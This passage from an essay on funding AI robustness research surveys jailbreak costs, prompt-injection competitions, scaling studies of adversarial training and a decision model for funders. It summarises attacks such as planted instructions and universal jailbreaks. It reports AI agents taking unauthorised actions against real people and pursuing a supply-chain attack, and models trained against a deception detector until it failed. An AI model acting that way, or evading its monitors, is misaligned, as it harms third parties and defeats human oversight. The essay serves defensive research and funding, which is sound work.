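The two models with no failures aren't secure either. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to a particular model's responses, including the technique AISI announced in February. That is a serious omission. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.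 Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Uneven safeguards are another problem for the incentive argument. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so for any task that all four models can do, the cost of misuse is the lowest figure in the table, $58. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude wouldn't change that figure, but it would rise to $278 if xAI only caught up with Google. Anthropic's spending protects Anthropic from blame, but it protects the public only from misuse that less guarded models can't help with.

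### Harms that don't fall on the company

Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would do harm H, and the company expects to bear a share s of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers and regulation. Then

value to society = Δp × H

value to the company = s × Δp × H

If a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an attack that does $10 billion in damage by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $10 million a year to society. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the damage would pay no more than $1 million a year for it.

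A large share of the harm from a jailbreak can fall on the AI company. AI Frontiers reports that an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyber tasks led the US government to shut a model down. Companies have less commercial reason to defend agents against prompt injection when a hijacked agent harms someone other than the customer, such as the people whose messages are in the user's inbox. They have the least reason when nobody can trace the harm to their model.

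Open-weight models are the clearest case. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every plainly worded harmful request, but three simple attacks worked on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject. The attacks took 15 minutes to two and a half hours of work and left the model nearly as capable as before. One was a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for the previous model, and it worked without changes.

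Struppek and colleagues ran all of this through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added classifiers like Anthropic's. The failure is therefore partly DeepSeek's choice, not just a result of releasing the weights. But those classifiers wouldn't protect downloaded copies of the model, which DeepSeek can't patch.

Other companies make money by running such models for customers, and some advertise the lack of refusals. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* promotes an updated version of the model by claiming it refused none of 840 security tasks. Many buyers will be honest security teams tired of refusals, but better safeguards could still reduce sales for a company like this.

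Open-weight models are catching up to closed ones. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### Keeping the strongest models away from the public

Companies can limit who uses a model, which is cheaper than making it robust. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group. Anthropic has also released one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards on each.

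A company can check who its users are and cut off anyone who misbehaves, as Greenblatt proposed for dangerous biology. It can do this far more thoroughly with 40 customers than with millions. Withholding a model completely also protects against jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet.

But a company that sells the same model to the public behind safeguards still needs those safeguards to work, because a jailbreak could give an attacker much of what the company reserved for its trusted customers. OpenAI put strict limits on the public versions of GPT-5.5, and AISI's experts got past them in six hours. Restricted access replaces robustness only for abilities that the public version lacks even when jailbroken.

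The protection may not last long either. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios reported that by early May 2026, GPT-5.5 was already ahead of Mythos on a range of hacking tests. A few months can still be useful if software companies use them to fix vulnerabilities, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same argument for strong safeguards on the most capable models. In October 2026, AISI published a study of another weakness in restricted access, which is that AI coding agents may be able to rebuild biological tools from limited published information.

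Vetting users doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is presumably among the most trustworthy customers an AI company could have, but during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In an October 2026 follow-up, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models.

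### What is left for outside money

Independent testing is the most obvious gap. Companies do pay people to attack their products. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks of its classifiers, and OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 lists cyber tests by a private firm and by the American and British governments. But the company that pays for a bounty also decides what to test and what to publish. AISI is more independent, though its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, and its trends report doesn't name the models it compares, so a customer or regulator couldn't have used it to find out that Grok was easier to break than Claude.

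FAR.AI's named comparison could therefore also change companies' incentives, since a company at the bottom of a public ranking has more to lose. There is no evidence yet that it has done so. The next versions of Grok and Gemini will be a useful test, particularly if they are better at resisting the attacks FAR.AI kept private as well as those it described.

Safeguards for open-weight models need outside money more, but there are fewer promising ideas to spend it on. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for open protein models and had little effect on other abilities, but that further training might restore what the filtering removed. Developers that give their models away have little commercial reason to measure how much further training that would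 take, but an academic group could measure it using only the public weights.

The case for basic research on jailbreaks is more mixed. If Timm and colleagues are right that known methods would fix the weakest models, Google and xAI need a reason to use those methods rather than another paper. Research is more likely to help in cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests look alike and a strict filter drives customers away. Outside researchers can also publish everything they learn, whereas Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect their system.

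Failures in helper models are the threats that affect customers least directly. Anthropic's probes for questions about weapons could in principle also detect signs of misalignment, so some of the company's spending may help with these threats too. Anthropic considers the probes hard to fool because users can't easily manipulate a model's activations. Training can change those activations, however, and FAR.AI found that models trained against a detector changed their internal activity until it missed their deception. A probe that withstands 1,736 hours of attack by users might fail quickly when a model is trained against it, and Anthropic's bounty programme wouldn't reveal that weakness. By July 2026, the AI Security Institute had begun testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. A funder could pay independent teams to run similar tests on open models, because the teams wouldn't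 need a company's permission and could retrain a model against its own monitor.

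## What each side of the scale dispute should fund

A gap in what companies pay for is worth filling only if it won't close by itself. The best evidence on whether the gap will close comes from research on small language models, image classifiers, and models that reason at length before answering, and from a public competition to hijack commercial AI agents.

### Larger models without extra training

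FAR.AI began testing language models for this in 2024. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models that range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text with the same procedure. They adapted the models to four simple tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email. The attacker could add ten tokens to the end of a text, chosen either at random or with a search guided by the model's gradients. Spam is still spam with ten extra tokens at the end, so it is clear whether an attack succeeded.

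Larger models tended to be harder to fool, but the effect was weak. Chance differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling in size and sometimes a tenfold increase, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, added a third attack, three more tasks and the newer Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The results depended heavily on the task. When Pythia models judged film reviews, the gradient attack worked almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

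Size helped most clearly when Qwen models had to refuse harmful requests, but those models had already had safety training. Anyone relying on scale should therefore rely on large models that also get the safety training companies already do, because size alone is unreliable.

### The slope test

Howe and colleagues also put their models through repeated rounds of adversarial training. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computing power, because each round used more.

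These figures come from attacks of a fixed strength, and a real attacker can also spend more. The slope test compares how fast the two sides' costs rise. Let D be the computing power the defender spends on adversarial training, and A the computing power an attacker needs to reach some fixed success rate, which was 2% in this study. Suppose that

A = c × Dˢ

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope s. The constant c sets the height of the line. The table shows what happens when the defender spends 100 times as much.

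| Slope s | Increase in the attacker's cost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | Attacker |
| 1 | 100 times | Neither |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | Defender |

Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size, so an attacker who matched each doubling of the defender's spending would succeed more and more often. Gleave (2024) described the two costs as rising in proportion, which would be a slope of 1, in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, an October 2024 talk about the earlier results. The later results are worse for defenders, and the slopes were lower still when the attacker used a method the model hadn't trained against.

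In these experiments, extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders, but larger models helped defenders more. For a given amount of defence, attackers needed more computing power to break a larger adversarially trained model. If that trend continues, breaking a large enough model will eventually take more computing power than defending it.

Defenders gain from scale partly because every attack has to run the model, and larger models take more compute to run. Before adversarial training, fooling a large Qwen model took about as many attack steps as fooling a small one, although larger Pythia models took more steps than smaller ones. Gleave also pointed out that a more capable model is a more valuable target.

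He said that defenders had to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers. This is less alarming than it sounds, because D covers protecting a model against everyone, while A covers an attack on one input. But people can reuse a universal jailbreak across many inputs. For misuse, funders most need to know how much more attackers must spend on a universal jailbreak as defenders spend more. Howe and colleagues didn't measure this, because they attacked each input separately.

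It is also unclear how much size helps against unfamiliar attacks. Among models trained against stray words at the end of a text, larger ones were better at resisting attacks that put the words near the end, but models of every size failed when the words came at the beginning. In the first study, large models trained only against random words resisted the gradient attack much better than small ones did, but in the later study small models gained more from this kind of training.

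### How far scale could take image classifiers

Researchers can make longer-range forecasts for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated pictures. For pictures of perfect quality, their formula for a network's error under attack is

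error = a/Nᵅ + b/Mᵝ + E

where N is the size of the network, M is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. As N and M grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. That remainder corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so on this forecast no amount of scaling would bring the score to 100%.

The ceiling seems to come mostly from the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, which scored 73.71%. The attack had sometimes made a picture look like a different object, or like nothing in particular. Assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly, their average score would also be about 90%. Leaving out 727 pictures that no longer matched their labels raised the network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.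 The comparison slightly favours people, because the attack was aimed at the network.

Even the 90% is far out of reach. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match people, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their best network had used a little over 10²¹, so matching people would take up to a billion times as much computation, or 30 doublings. That would take 30 years if the computing power for such work doubled every year, or 15 years if it doubled every six months. They concluded that the field needs more efficient training methods and better network designs.

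This is good evidence that scaling up a poor method can take too long to be useful. It is weaker evidence about language models, which can reason about a suspicious input instead of labelling it in one step.

### Longer reasoning

To test whether such reasoning helps, OpenAI let two of its models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend more computing power on each answer (Zaremba et al., 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). In one task, the model had to do arithmetic while ignoring a planted message telling it to answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the attackers' success rate often fell towards zero, although OpenAI hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

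Longer reasoning also improves performance on ordinary tasks, whereas adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for longer reasoning, so philanthropists don't need to.

More reasoning helped much less with misuse. Attackers could still rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues explained that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows, but somebody has to write a rule without loopholes.

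*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in 12 open models. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 100 tokens to 16,000 increased the share of planted instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. A 160-fold increase in the limit therefore cut failures by a factor of about 2.6, and the test used fixed instructions that nobody had adapted to the model. Longer reasoning brought no clear gain against harmful requests.

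Longer reasoning can even do harm if attackers can read it. Wu and colleagues explained this with the same formula that makes Greenblatt's monitors look effective. If every extra token has a small chance of revealing something harmful, a long enough chain of reasoning almost certainly will. By this measure, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. The practical danger depends on the attack, since an agent may mention a planted instruction in its reasoning without following it.

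Scale and dedicated training may also work better together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, such as those trained on attacked data. If so, training research could help later increases in computing power add more robustness.

### Are more capable products harder to attack?

The best comparison of deployed models comes from a competition organised by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

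Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was only −0.31, and one that large would arise by chance about three times in ten if the two were unrelated. A correlation of −0.31 implies that capability accounts for roughly 10% of the variation in robustness, close to AISI's figure of less than 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often.

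Within the Claude family, however, robustness rose with capability. Attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, the least capable of the three models tested, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Three models are weak evidence, but the pattern fits FAR.AI's finding that size helps more when developers also train for robustness. The full sample has only 13 models, so the data are compatible with anything from capability strongly improving robustness to mildly reducing it.

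Newer models resist attacks better. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But every model tested in the paper was easier to hijack when a more capable AI system attacked it. A low success rate for human attackers therefore doesn't show that defenders are ahead, because attackers benefit from better models too.

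### Three bets

Someone who expects scale to make models robust before models that could help cause a catastrophe are in wide use should pay for measurement and temporary safeguards. Measurement can show which weaknesses are disappearing on their own and which need new methods. Temporary safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what an agent can do without permission, protect people until more robust models arrive.

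The most useful measurement would be a slope test on commercial models. Testers would attack each new generation with the best AI systems available, and companies would disclose what they had spent on defence. For example, AISI reported a 40-fold rise in the effort needed to break biological safeguards. If the cost of defence rose by a smaller factor, the slope was above 1, which would be excellent news. Outsiders can't check this without the companies' figures.

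Someone who thinks robustness needs dedicated research should fund new training methods, theory and work on large models. Howe and colleagues suggested that latent adversarial training, which finds attacks with less computation, might shift the slope in the defender's favour. Theorists could define which altered inputs should count as valid attacks, since Bartoldson and colleagues showed that the standard definition fails even for small images. Funders also need to pay for a lot of computing power or get researchers access to a company's models. FAR.AI's largest Pythia model had about 12 billion parameters, and Gleave wanted to see adversarial training on a scale that a non-profit can't afford.

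Funders can also use the slope test to judge new methods. Halving the success rate of today's attacks may only mean that attackers need slightly more resources, but a method that raises the slope becomes more valuable as attackers and defenders both use more resources.

Funders who think models may never become robust should fund fault-tolerant design. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, so switching to another model would be a poor backup. They recommended designs that stop untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. For example, an agent that reads email might be unable to send money unless a person approves the payment. For helper models, these funders should support the varied monitors that FAR.AI proposed.

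| Bet | People it needs | Result that would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale will make models robust in time | Evaluators, expert attackers, statisticians and engineers who run monitoring systems | Over several generations, companies spend more on defence but attackers with the newest AI systems break in as easily as before |
| Robustness needs dedicated research | Designers of training methods, theorists and engineers who can train large models | New models resist adaptive attacks using only existing methods, or several well-funded teams make no progress even on a simplified problem |
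| Robustness may never come | Security engineers, AI control researchers and people who can play the part of a misaligned model | Attackers repeatedly fool all of a system's varied monitors at once, or single models become robust enough to need no backup |

The results in the last column also suggest what to fund next. If existing methods turn out to be enough, funders of robustness research can leave the problem to companies. If well-funded teams keep failing, they should fund fault-tolerant design instead.

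Both sides can fund some of the same projects, such as a system that limits an agent's permissions. Funders who expect scale to make models robust can treat it as a temporary safeguard, while those who don't can treat it as a permanent one. But a safeguard designed only to stop human criminals for the next year may fail against a capable, misaligned model.

### An illustrative model of the choice

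A simple calculation shows how much the scale dispute should affect a funder's choice. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Let p be the chance that scale solves the problem in time. Let q be the chance that robustness research succeeds if scale doesn't, and r the same chance for fault-tolerant design. Suppose both programmes cost the same and each either solves the whole problem or achieves nothing. If scale solves the problem, neither programme was needed, so

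value of robustness research = (1 − p) × q

value of fault-tolerant design = (1 − p) × r

Both values contain the factor (1 − p), so p can't affect which is larger. A funder choosing between the two programmes only needs to compare q with r and can ignore the scale dispute. The dispute matters when comparing either programme with other uses of the money. The table assumes that q is 5%, r is 10%, and another use of the money is worth 3%, measured the same way.

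| | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness research | 2.5% | 1% |
| Fault-tolerant design | 5% | 2% |
| Rival use | 3% | 3% |

Fault-tolerant design is the best of the three options at p = 50%, but the rival use is best at p = 80%, with the switch at 70%. Robustness research beats the rival use only if p is below 40%. In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of anything solving robustness before transformative AI. That would put p at 20% or less, where both programmes beat the rival use.

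The chance q applies only to cases where scale has failed. Scale might fail because the problem is very hard, so q should be lower than a researcher's general optimism about the field would suggest. This affects r less, because fault-tolerant design doesn't require robust models.

The model leaves out harm that occurs before scale solves the problem. Suppose fault-tolerant design can provide protection during that period, and that this protection is worth a quarter of the full benefit. At p = 80%, this adds 0.8 × 10% × 0.25, or 2 percentage points, to the value of fault-tolerant design, bringing its total to 4%, which is higher than the rival's.

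The ranking can also depend on p if one option offers protection earlier, because a company could start using a new monitor next year, while a new training method might not arrive before scale solves the problem. If q were 10% and r were 8%, robustness research would lead 8% to 6.8% at p = 20%, but fault-tolerant design would lead 3.2% to 2% at p = 80%.

The comparison also leaves out overlap between the two bets. With the original numbers, if the two programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works when scale doesn't is 14.5%, slightly less than the 15% from adding q and r. More importantly, the programmes may help each other, since monitors that are harder to fool make a fault-tolerant design more likely to work. If a robustness programme fell short of a full solution but still raised r from 10% to 13%, the programme's value at p = 50% would rise by about 1.4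 percentage points, enough to exceed that of the rival programme.

Research can also speed up the effect of scale. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* suggests that better training could do this by making extra reasoning more effective. A project that raised p from 50% to 53% would be worth nearly 3 percentage points, more than the 2.5 points that robustness research is worth in the model. Even someone fairly confident in scale could therefore have good reason to fund training research, provided that its benefits grow as models do.
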